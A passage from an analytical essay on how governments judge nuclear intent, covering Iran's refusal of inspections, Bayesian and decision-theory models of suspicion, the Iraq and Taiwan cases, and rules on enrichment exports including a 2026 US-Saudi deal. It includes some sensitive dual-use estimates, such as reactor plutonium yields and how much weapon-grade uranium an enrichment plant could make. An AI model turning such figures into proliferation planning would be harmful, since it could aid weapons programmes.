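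Iran says it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb the sites again. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, quotes officials calling the demand for inspections "irrational" and "materially impracticable". Officials also fear that inspection data will reach the Americans who select targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA. The United States has made this fear easier to defend by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran's mission complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi replied that the IAEA would protect confidential information.

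Security is a reasonable ground for withholding precise locations, but Iran could declare how much uranium survived without first revealing where each container is. Its safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends inspections during a war, and Iran has not used the NPT's procedure for leaving the treaty. In November, the four Western powers said that no technical obstacle prevented access and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

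Iran has since kept to its position. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections under threat of attack while it refused to condemn the strikes. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) also reports his claim that Iran built sites underground because of American and Israeli threats. The bombing makes that claim somewhat more plausible, though deep tunnels would suit a weapons programme equally well. According to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, Iran also wants a formal end to the war, an end to the naval blockade, reparations and the release of frozen assets before any nuclear talks.

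A government hiding a weapons effort would refuse inspectors access, but one that feared another attack might do the same, so Iran's refusal is weaker evidence than either side claims. Opening the sites would not restore everything that inspectors knew in June 2025. They would have to recover containers from collapsed tunnels, measure damaged ones, and estimate how much uranium had leaked. If a tenth of the stock enriched to 60% were still missing after that, the gap would be just over one significant quantity, and measurements might not show whether the uranium was lost in the rubble or taken away.

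## Which counts for most: trust, alliance or transparency?

How a foreign government interprets Iran's refusal to open its bombed sites depends largely on what that government already believed. But trust need not explain the whole difference between the four cases. A government can respond very differently to two states that it thinks equally likely to want a bomb, perhaps because only one of the bombs would threaten it, or because it could stop only one of them. Consent, sanctions and air strikes are all responses, and they are not enough on their own to show what a government believes.

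### Belief and response

Relations between two states can change the response to surplus capacity in four ways:

- They can change the starting estimate of intent, meaning how likely the observer thinks the other state is to want weapons before looking at its stock.
- They can change the weight the observer gives to new evidence, such as an inspection report.
- They can change the harm the observer expects if it assumes peaceful intent and turns out to be wrong.
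- They can change the leverage the observer has to prevent a weapon.

Only the starting estimate and the weight of evidence concern what the observer believes about a state's intent. Harm concerns what would follow from a bomb, and leverage concerns what anyone could do about it. If the United States withdrew its troops from South Korea, it would lose much of its leverage there but learn nothing about what Seoul had wanted before the withdrawal. The withdrawal might well change what Seoul wanted afterwards, as American withdrawals did in the 1970s, and the observer would then have to revise its estimate.

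A simple decision rule shows how much can change while belief stays the same. Let p be the probability that a state wants weapons, H the harm a weapon would do to the observer, q the chance that a measure such as sanctions would prevent it, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

p·q·H > C, or p > C / (q·H)

The table applies this rule to four invented observers who all put the probability of weapons intent at 10%. The units of harm and cost are arbitrary.

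| Observer | Harm (H) | Chance of success (q) | Cost (C) | Acts if p is above | Acts at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with a workable measure | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 4% | Yes |
| Distant partner | 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | No |
| Protector with strong leverage | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Rival with little leverage | 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 20% | No |

A protector needs very little suspicion to act, and it can usually act quietly. In 1975, for example, Washington could threaten to withhold reactor credits and military protection from South Korea. A rival with little leverage mostly protests, as Beijing does today, because it has much to fear from a Japanese bomb but few means of preventing one. How harshly or loudly a government responds is therefore a poor measure of how much it distrusts the other state.

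Trust, alliance and transparency play different roles in the rule, so they are not competing explanations of the same kind. Trust is mostly a name for the starting estimate, and transparency supplies evidence that can change it. Alliance can affect everything in the rule, including the downsides of acting, because sanctions on an ally also damage the alliance.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it is

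odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the state wants weapons ÷ chance of it if the state is peaceful)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a state that wants weapons is three times as likely as a peaceful one to hold surplus material, and a peaceful state is five times as likely to pass an inspection. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The table shows two observers who agree on both ratios but start with different odds that the state wants weapons.

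| | Trusting observer | Wary observer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of weapons intent | 1 to 99 (1%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| After learning of the surplus (× 3) | 3 to 99 (about 3%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| After a clean inspection (÷ 5) | 0.6 to 99 (about 0.6%) | 0.6 to 1 (37.5%) |

Both observers have reasoned correctly from the same facts. The surplus adds two percentage points to the trusting observer's estimate and 25 to the wary observer's, so the first can reasonably be unconcerned by a stock that alarms the second. The clean inspection more than offsets the surplus for both, but the wary observer still sees a more than one in three chance that the state wants weapons, which few governments would ignore.

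An alliance can be a sound reason to start with a low estimate of the odds that a state will seek nuclear weapons, because a state under another's nuclear protection has less need of its own. That reason is now weaker. Dalton (2026) writes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are under the American nuclear umbrella, whereas earlier worries centred on states such as Iraq, Libya and Iran. Treating alliance with Washington as near proof of peaceful intent therefore relies on conditions that have partly changed.

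The ratio for the surplus is also debatable. If a peaceful state with Japan's crowded fuel pools would have accumulated plutonium just as readily, the ratio is close to one and the stock is almost no evidence about intent. The ratio for Iran's 60% uranium should be well above three, because so few peaceful programmes have any use for it. With a ratio of 20, even the trusting observer's estimate would rise from 1% to about 17%. Evidence that strong should worry a state's friends as well, so the grade of Iran's uranium is a better argument against Iran than the size of its stock.

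### When evidence brings observers together

On these assumptions, more clean inspections would bring the two observers' estimates closer. After four of them, the wary observer's estimate would fall from 75% to about 0.5%, and the trusting observer's from 3% to about 0.005%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 99, but the difference would no longer matter for policy because both estimates would be tiny.

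This result holds only if neither observer starts out completely certain, because no evidence can change odds of zero. The observers must also roughly agree on how likely each finding would be from a peaceful state and from a deceptive one. Each inspection must add new information. The IAEA's repeated broader conclusions for Japan are only partly independent, because a weakness in the agency's methods one year would probably still be there the next. Finally, the state's intent must stay the same. A clean finding for 2015 reveals little about the intent of a government that took office in 2025, which is why Beijing can focus on Takaichi's remarks without disputing what inspectors found under her predecessors.

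Agreement on what a finding means is usually the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a peaceful state would pass an inspection 95% of the time and a state seeking weapons 19% of the time, which gives the ratio of five used above. A wary observer who thinks a clever state could fool the inspectors might raise the 19% to 90%. The ratio would then be only 1.06, and a clean inspection would lower the observer's estimate that the state is seeking weapons from 75% to 74%. Four clean inspections would lower it to 71%. More openness of the same kind barely helps, because the observer distrusts the evidence.

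The evidence can even make observers disagree more. Someone who is 75% sure that a state is cheating, and who thinks a clean result is twice as likely from a well-prepared cheat as from an honest state, would be 86% sure after seeing one. People reason this way whenever they call unusual openness a smokescreen.

Several disputes in the four cases have this form. Iran dismisses the intelligence files against it as forgeries, and the Chinese report of January 2026 does not address the IAEA's conclusions on Japan. Brazil and Argentina largely avoid the problem because Argentine inspectors help produce the account of Brazil's uranium that Argentina has to trust.

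Removing nuclear material, unlike inspecting it, reduces the stock a state could use for a bomb. Iran shipped uranium to Russia under the 2015 deal, and Japan returned plutonium to the United States. Observers who disagree about either country's intentions can still agree that its stock shrank.

### Four theories of threat

In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958), the American political scientist J. David Singer described perceived threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so there is no perceived threat if either is zero. This explains why a large stock in trusted hands may cause little alarm, but the formula fails if capability is simply the size of the stock. Japan's 1,240 domestic significant quantities multiplied by the trusting observer's 3% for intent come to 37, while Iran's 10.6 multiplied by the wary observer's 75% come to 8. Japan would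 then be the greater threat even to an observer who trusts it and distrusts Iran. The formula works better if the first few weapons add a lot to estimated capability and further ones add almost nothing.

Singer's formula doesn't explain how observers estimate intent. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. Jervis did not regard this as simply irrational, since most evidence about other states is ambiguous and an official who started afresh with every report would be lost. But a well-founded belief and a prejudice look alike from outside, because both lead observers to explain away awkward facts. One rough test is whether observers ever change their minds about a friend. American officials passed this test in the 1970s, when they concluded that South Korea, an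 ally they were defending, wanted the means to build a nuclear bomb.

Jervis also proposed that officials see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are. That pattern fits the Chinese report's claim that the Japanese right had carefully orchestrated a series of remarks by different politicians. It also fits any American account that treats each Iranian step as part of a single plan.

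His later article *Deterrence and Perception* separates the harm a threat could do from how likely the other side seems to carry it out, and warns that deterrence can misfire if the two sides disagree about either. It adds that one side may even welcome what the other intends as punishment. Iran showed a milder version of this problem after 2018, when it used sanctions and sabotage as occasions to enrich uranium further.

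Officials within one government can also judge intent by different signs. Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how leaders and intelligence services assessed adversaries, including British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. She found that leaders tended to rely on vivid personal impressions, often from meetings, while intelligence services gave more weight to military capabilities. Her findings are evidence about perceived intent itself, which most research in the field does not measure directly. They also suggest that officials in Washington may hold different beliefs about Iran or South Korea at the same time. In 2025, for example, the president and his intelligence director openly disagreed about Iran.

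In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Stephen Walt argued that states form alliances against threats rather than against power alone. He named four sources of threat: a state's total resources, its proximity, its offensive forces and its apparent intentions. Proximity helps explain why China worries more about Japan than the United States does, and why Israel worries more about Iran than Brazil does. Walt's theory also makes it harder to explain trust by alliance. If states ally with those they do not fear, an alliance is partly a result of low perceived threat, and the correlation between the two is weak evidence of which came first.

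Alexander Wendt goes furthest in explaining threat by relationships. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), he observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. He argued that material capability has no fixed meaning until states share some understanding of each other, which they build through repeated dealings. The example shows convincingly that the threats differ, but it is a weak test of why, since Britain also differs from North Korea in its government, record and interests. American caution towards the Shah, a friend, counts against the strongest version of the theory. Brazil and Argentina fit it much better, because years of visits and joint inspection turned a source of rivalry into an ordinary industry even though enrichment continued.

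### What voters say they would do

Friendship, form of government and past record occur together in real states, so case histories can't separate their effects. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researcher invents the state and assigns its features at random.

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. Tomz and Weeks asked roughly 1,270 Americans and 760 Britons whether they would support a military strike on the nuclear sites of a country close to developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The scenarios also specified details such as whether it was an ally, so that respondents would not simply take "democracy" to mean "friend". In the United States, about 53% favoured striking a non-democracy and 42% a democracy. In Britain the figures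 were about 34% and 21%. Form of government therefore changed support by 11 to 13 percentage points, even though the country was developing the same weapon in each case.

The main outcome in this experiment is support for a policy, not perceived intent. Answers to follow-up questions suggested that respondents were less willing to attack a democracy mainly because they felt less threatened and had moral objections, rather than because they feared a strike would be costly or would fail. Perceived threat is the closest the experiment comes to measuring beliefs about intent, though it probably also includes some expectation of harm. Moral reluctance would instead raise the cost of acting in the decision rule above, so it could protect a democracy from attack even if voters suspected its motives.

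Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argued that race, rather than democracy itself, explains Americans' reluctance to attack democracies, because Americans who read the word "democracy" picture a mostly white country. In their new version of the experiment, a third of respondents learned only the country's form of government, while the rest also learned its racial make-up. Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed those data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* and disagreed. If race were the hidden cause, stating it should have weakened the effect of democracy. On the survey's scale of support for strikes, that effect was −0.31 when race was unstated and −0.25 when it was stated, a difference of 0.06 that was well within chance (p = 0.74). Describing the country as white or non-white had no statistically significant effect of its own (p = 0.15).

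The reanalysis also draws on an earlier survey that asked people to guess the country's racial make-up. Only about 16% thought a democracy was likely to be majority white, against 6% for a non-democracy. Tomz and Weeks were defending their own earlier finding, which is some reason for caution. In their critics' second, larger survey, describing the country as non-white appeared to weaken the effect of democracy, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). But Tomz and Weeks's central argument is sound, because the critics' own data do not show the steps that their explanation needs.

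The democracy effect also appears outside the United States and Britain. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated four well-known experiments, including the one on this effect, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They recruited around 3,000 attentive respondents in each country in early 2023 and found that the results of all four generalized well. All seven countries are democracies, so the study cannot show how people in China or Iran would react to the same scenarios.

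None of these experiments directly tests whether voters accept an ally having nuclear weapons, but American opinion polls suggest that most do not. In a poll by the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), a Washington research institute, and the polling company YouGov, only 20% of Americans supported South Korea developing nuclear weapons, and 24% supported Japan or Australia doing so, according to KEI's *America's Nuclear Red Line*. Another survey summary, KEI (2025), describes Americans as divided on whether South Korea and Japan should develop nuclear weapons or host American ones. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though differences in question wording or answer options may explain part of the gap. Both measure what respondents want allies to do, not what they think allies secretly intend.

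Official policy is close to the stricter of these results. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe, although CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* notes that the administration's wider approach still worries observers at home and abroad.

Voters are also willing to put pressure on allies. *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,502 Americans, who preferred economic sanctions and cuts in military aid to public criticism when an ally worked against American interests. They were markedly less willing to punish a democratic ally than an undemocratic one, but a formal treaty with the United States made no significant difference. The offences included buying weapons from Russia or China and refusing to send troops, but not building enrichment plants, so the experiment is more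 relevant to leverage over allies than to nuclear suspicion. Still, as in the 2013 result, Americans seem to give a country more credit for being a democracy than for having signed a treaty.

### What governments have done

Governments may not behave as voters say they would, particularly when officials decide in secret. Studies of what governments actually do cover real decisions but, unlike the experiments, lack random assignment.

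Attacks on nuclear programmes are the most extreme response, and they are rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials were targeted in states without nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck or seriously considered striking another's nuclear facilities. They compared these with the many cases in which countries did neither. An attack was more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged.

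Their estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. The interval is well above zero but very wide, as expected with so few attacks, so the data are much stronger evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Fox and colleagues got the same estimate in 2020 by rerunning the original code on the original data. This confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether the result would hold with other data or assumptions.

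Fuhrmann and Kreps interpret the pattern as evidence that states attack when they believe the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They found little sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Their interpretation is plausible, but they observed only policy and conditions that probably shape belief. Past war could make an attack more likely because it raises suspicion or the expected harm, or because the two sides already have military plans for each other.

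The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fall outside the study's period but fit its pattern closely. Iran has a long history of violence with both Israel and the United States, an autocratic government, and foreign policy aims opposed to theirs. Japan, Brazil and South Korea also have nuclear programmes that might worry Washington, but from its perspective they meet none of these three conditions today, apart from Japan's war with the United States more than eighty years ago. Because the three conditions tend to occur together, Iran's case alone cannot show which one matters most.

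Matthew Kroenig's *Force or Friendship?* tests friendship more directly by comparing two explanations of how great powers responded to nuclear proliferation between 1945 and 2000. The first, which he calls political relationship theory, is that states oppose nuclear weapons for their enemies and worry less about them for their friends. The second is that great powers oppose nuclear weapons in any country they can send forces into, even a friendly one, because they would lose the ability to attack or coerce it. A power that could not have used force there anyway loses less. Kroenig found some support for both explanations but considerably more for military reach.

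Kroenig also explains policy rather than perceived intent, and his explanation belongs mostly under expected harm. It fits the American record with Park and the Shah, since Washington opposed a weapons option for partners it did not expect to fight. But it can't explain why the United States now treats the four states so differently, because American forces can reach all of them. Kroenig was also studying opposition to nuclear weapons, while most of the dispute over Japan, Brazil and South Korea concerns civilian plants. His finding is more useful as a warning that even friendly states can face opposition.

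### Scoring the cases

The table gives each state scores from 0 to 2, where 2 is the most favourable. The scores are judgements from Washington's point of view, and another observer would score at least alliance differently.

| State | Past conduct | Alliance with the US | Transparency | Treatment by Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan today | 2: accounting lapses at declared plants | 2: treaty and nuclear protection | 2: Additional Protocol | 2: advance consent to reprocessing |
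| Brazil since 2004 | 1: secret programme, over by about 1990 | 1: defence pact without nuclear protection | 1: safeguards and ABACC, no Additional Protocol | 2: enrichment plant accepted |
| South Korea since 2004 | 1: weapons programme in the 1970s, undeclared experiments until 2000 | 2: treaty and nuclear protection | 2: Additional Protocol | 1: plants refused or delayed, no punishment |
| Iran today | 0: long concealment and two non-compliance findings | 0: adversary | 0: most sites closed to inspectors | 0: sanctions and war |
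| The Shah's Iran, 1974 to 1978 | 2: no known breach, despite his reported remark about a bomb | 1: close partner without nuclear protection | 1: safeguards, before the Additional Protocol existed | 1: reactors offered, reprocessing restricted |

Five cases are too few to estimate how much each factor weighs, but they can refute claims that a factor is always enough or always necessary. South Korea has the strongest kind of alliance and accepted the Additional Protocol, yet Washington still holds back its plans and it has no plant, so neither alliance nor transparency is enough on its own to win acceptance. Brazil got its plant without a full American guarantee, a clean record or the Additional Protocol, so none of these is necessary. American officials restricted the Shah even though he had no known breach, so a clean record is not enough either.

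In the table, South Korea scores at least as well as Brazil on conduct, alliance and transparency, yet Washington has treated it worse. If a better score never counts against a state, no weighting of these three factors can explain that result. Something else must have mattered, and the most likely candidates are South Korea's border with North Korea, Washington's much greater leverage over Seoul, and the fact that Brazil already had centrifuges while South Korea had to ask for permission to start.

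This conclusion depends heavily on Brazil, because among the other four cases a better score never brings worse treatment. It also depends on scoring Brazil's and South Korea's past conduct equally. Someone who thinks breaking a safeguards agreement is much worse than running a secret programme before signing one would give South Korea a lower score, and could then explain its treatment by conduct alone. The Shah's Iran also scores at least as well as Brazil and received worse treatment, but this comparison is looser because the cases are three decades apart and Washington worried mainly about plutonium in Iran and enrichment in Brazil.

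Where comparisons between countries cannot settle the question, changes within a single country can help. American policy toward Iran hardened after the revolution, which suggests that hostility had an effect of its own. The 2015 deal suggests that transparency did too, because Iran's past record had not changed and its relations with Washington stayed poor. Openness, together with limits on enrichment, could evidently improve a rival's treatment, but the improvement did not outlast a change of American president.

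The evidence suggests that American officials judge a state's intent more by its past conduct than by whether it is an ally, but that political relations matter more in how they respond. Officials suspected both Park and the Shah while calling them allies, and they were relaxed about Brazil after it had visibly given up its weapons work. When they suspected a partner, they used contract terms and private warnings, whereas suspicion of Iran led to sanctions and eventually bombing. Iran's greater breaches explain some of that difference, but five cases are too few to show how much.

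A better test would be a hostile state with a clean recent record and full inspection. None of the five fits that description from Washington's point of view, but Japan comes close from Beijing's. Chinese officials still express suspicion of Japan in public, despite more than twenty years of favourable IAEA findings. Their private beliefs are harder to know, so even this case cannot settle how far transparency can reassure a rival.

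## How often have such readings been wrong, and would one rule for all do better?

Nobody can give a reliable error rate for judgements about nuclear intent, because the ones that can't be checked are left out of the count. An overestimate comes to light only if outsiders later get full access to the country, and an underestimate only if someone finds the hidden work. In *Misestimation* (2014), Montgomery and Mount compared American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what later became known, and found errors in both directions. Outsiders later learned the truth about Iraq, whose bad record they had taken as proof of a weapons programme that no longer existed, and about Taiwan, which was secretly working towards a bomb while under American protection.

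### Iraq's missing programme

Observers at first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and later overestimated it. In the 1980s Iraq was an NPT member under comprehensive safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly found its declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting. Western intelligence services had missed most of this work.

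The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. In 1991 Iraq destroyed many of its banned weapons and much of the related equipment secretly and without full records, so it could not later prove what it had destroyed. It also kept lying about its past weapons work. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had begun a rushed attempt to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

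In October 2002, therefore, American analysts knew of Iraq's long record of deception but had very little fresh information. They also knew that Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. Most of the agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, but the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed.

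Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and corrected the nuclear part of this judgement before the war began. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Vice President Dick Cheney said nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began that week. American leaders already believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, so they took the lack of findings as a sign of good concealment.

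The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to recover the capability once sanctions ended. The pre-war analysts had therefore misjudged his actions more than his aims. Saddam told his FBI interrogator that he had limited his cooperation partly because he worried more about Iran seeing Iraq's weakness than about how Washington would react.

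A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's banned weapons, and that analysts had come to demand proof that the weapons did not exist. Robert Jervis, who also studied the failure, thought that suspicion was a reasonable inference from Iraq's history but that the agencies had stated it with far too much confidence. He seems right, since Iraq's past concealment justified sending inspectors back but not ignoring what they found. The same caution applies to Iran's closed sites today, although Iran, unlike Iraq in 2002, is known to have had hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

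### Taiwan's secret work

Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States from 1955 until the beginning of 1980, and it ratified the NPT in 1970. But it had begun planning a nuclear weapons option after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Canada sold it a 40-megawatt research reactor, similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. A reactor of that type makes roughly 0.9 g of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so Taiwan's would make nearly 11 kg in 300 days at full power, more than one significant quantity.

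American officials were suspicious early, because the reactor and a planned reprocessing laboratory made little sense for an island that was buying its power reactors from the United States. In 1976, after pressure from Washington, Taiwan promised not to reprocess. Within about a year, Washington made it stop further plutonium work and shut the reactor for a time. Scientists at Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research quietly resumed weapons-related work in the 1980s.

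Washington learned of this mainly from Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, who had been informing the CIA for years. In January 1988 the agency brought him to the United States. American officials then confronted Taipei, and Taiwan shut down the reactor that year. IAEA inspections had hindered the work but not ended it.

An observer who trusted Taiwan because of its alliance, its NPT membership and its 1976 promise would have missed the programme. Washington detected it by spying on its partner and, as Taiwan's protector, had the leverage to end the work quietly. Beijing would have been right to suspect Taipei, so a state's suspicion of a rival is not wrong just because the two are rivals. That includes Beijing's suspicion of Japan.

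### Three answers to the double standard

Defenders of unequal treatment say governments should treat states differently because the states have behaved differently. On this view, one rule already applies to everyone, since any state keeps the confidence of others by honoring its safeguards agreement and loses it by hiding nuclear work. Republican senator John Cornyn made a version of this argument about Saudi Arabia in early December 2026. He called comparisons with Iran "a false equivalency" because Iran was "hell-bent" on a weapon, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report.

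The argument works well for Iran after 2003 but less well for some other pairs of states. In April 2004, during the dispute over Resende, Cole Bucy pointed out in *Iran and Brazil* (The National Interest) that Iran had signed the Additional Protocol and Brazil had refused to. Bucy thought Washington was really pressing Iran harder because the regime was hostile and supported terrorism, neither of which is a valid ground under the NPT. He still expected Iran's own behaviour to decide its fate.

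A rule based on records also has to define what a record includes. Saudi Arabia has no known breach of the NPT, but its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb his country would follow "as soon as possible". South Korea's president rejects nuclear weapons, though the country broke its safeguards agreement with secret experiments that it disclosed in 2004. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argues that Seoul has the stronger record and deserves at least what Washington is considering for Riyadh. The editorial leaves out those experiments when it claims that South Korea has consistently complied with safeguards. Seoul does have the better inspection record since then, because it accepts the Additional Protocol and Saudi Arabia does not.

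Many developing countries regard the practice as discrimination. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, holds that every NPT member may choose its own fuel cycle, and that a few suppliers have no authority to decide which members are responsible. Its members often cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 decision to exempt India from its main trade restrictions, even though India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. India received better terms than NPT members that had promised not to build weapons.

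The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson made a related argument in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999). Western experts, he wrote, often say that poor countries cannot afford nuclear weapons, that deterrence between them would be unstable, and that they lack the technical skill and political maturity to keep them safely. He answered that the United States and the Soviet Union had spent lavishly while their own citizens were poor, come close to accidental war, and mishandled their weapons. He concluded that the distinction between responsible and irresponsible owners owes much to colonial habits of thought.

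Gusterson was writing about weapons, so his argument applies to civilian plants only by analogy. It does give readers reason to be suspicious of phrases like "responsible nuclear state." But a division between the West and the rest does not fit the cases well. Washington accepted enrichment in Brazil and is considering it for Saudi Arabia, while restricting it in South Korea, a rich democracy and ally. The non-aligned complaint about power fits better, since suppliers wrote most of the rules and can waive them for each other or for a customer they want.

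Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, would answer the charge of discrimination by restricting the capacity everywhere. Von Hippel has long campaigned to end civilian reprocessing in every country, including France and Japan. *After the Iran Deal* (2015), which he wrote with two colleagues, proposes putting enrichment plants under multinational control. Sokolski argues that the NPT gives no automatic right to make nuclear fuel, because some plants bring a state so close to a bomb that inspectors could not give warning in time. Both think governments should judge the plant rather than its owner, because a plant lasts for decades and its owner can change within months, as happened when the Shah's Iran became the Islamic Republic.

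This position handles the Taiwan problem best, because it does not require anyone to know what a partner wants. It would not have prevented the mistake over Iraq, because Iraq was already under an almost total ban in 2002 and the dispute was about whether it had hidden plants. A ban does make a hidden plant easier to interpret once found, because the owner cannot claim that it is for reactor fuel. The main difficulty is getting existing owners to agree. Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands all have enrichment plants, and a limit that exempted them would still treat states unequally.

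### Attempts at a general rule

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. States that gave up such plants would get reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price. The rule would have applied equally to friends and rivals from then on, but it would have rewarded states for having started early, as American policy towards Japan already did. The G8 countries agreed to a temporary freeze on new transfers, but other suppliers would not accept a permanent ban. Canada, a large uranium producer, wanted to keep the option of enriching its own.

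The proposal also covered only sales, not plants that countries built themselves. Brazil and Iran were both building their own, and neither country's plant was functioning at full scale yet. Washington accepted Brazil's within months of the proposal.

As an alternative, ElBaradei proposed in *The Economist* in October 2003 that enrichment and reprocessing be allowed only in plants under multinational control. No government could then use a plant for weapons without its partners noticing. An expert group he appointed reported in 2005 on several options, from stronger fuel-supply contracts to jointly owned plants. States that had plants saw little reason to share them, while those without feared a permanent loss of rights. Iran's experience with Eurodif, the French plant it part-owned, also showed that a share is worth little if the host country can refuse delivery.

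A modest part of the idea survived. The IAEA now owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, planned at up to 90 t, about enough for one full core of a large reactor. A member state can buy from it if a supplier cuts it off for political reasons, and does not have to give up its own enrichment to qualify. The reserve weakens one argument for building a national plant, but it does not restrict any state's enrichment.

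In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped seeking a ban on enrichment and reprocessing exports and adopted criteria for them instead. A supplier should authorise such exports only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Until the protocol is in place, the guidelines also allow "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", such as the one Argentina and Brazil have. Eligibility therefore depends on the safeguards a buyer has accepted rather than on who it is, which is better than relying on trust between friends. But the Arms Control Association (2026) notes that the criteria are not binding, and no outside body can overrule a supplier that interprets them loosely.

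Washington has preferred partners that renounce enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates did so in its 2009 nuclear agreement, a commitment that American officials came to call the "gold standard". Taiwan, which had once pursued nuclear weapons, made a similar promise in an agreement that took effect in 2014. Most other partners refused. The Emirates, the only Arab country to accept the gold standard, also obtained a clause that lets them ask for terms as good as any later American agreement gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. They could therefore ask to reopen their agreement if Saudi Arabia gets better terms.

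### The Saudi agreement

American and Saudi ministers signed such an agreement in July 2026. Like other American nuclear agreements, it bars military use and requires US consent before Saudi Arabia passes equipment or material to anyone else. But it departs from the gold standard on enrichment and from usual American practice on inspection.

| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | South Korea, 2015 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
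|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Below 20%, after a joint decision and written approval | Possible up to 5% after a joint study and further agreement; a second study could lead to just under 20% |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | Needs US consent | Needs US consent |
| Additional Protocol | Required | In force since 2004 | Not required |

Early news reports said the agreement would simply allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, while President Donald Trump said it would not. The published text leaves enrichment possible, with conditions. The two countries will spend two years studying the commercial case, proliferation risks and safeguards. According to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the United States has no obligation to transfer any fuel-cycle technology. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's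 *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, one contributor concludes that Washington has an effective veto, and two think a decision to permit enrichment is unlikely before the next administration.

The gap between the two enrichment ceilings is larger than it looks. Uranium enriched to the higher ceiling needs roughly two thirds less further work to reach weapon grade than uranium enriched to the lower one, according to the separative-work formula.

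Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet but plans two of 1,400 megawatts each. If they need as much enrichment per megawatt as Brazil's Angra 1, they will use roughly 330,000 SWU a year. A plant big enough to supply them could instead produce about 60 significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium a year. Its small size would make it struggle to compete with established suppliers. The Saudi case for using domestic ore is also weak. The Arms Control Association cites an international survey that found the country's known deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

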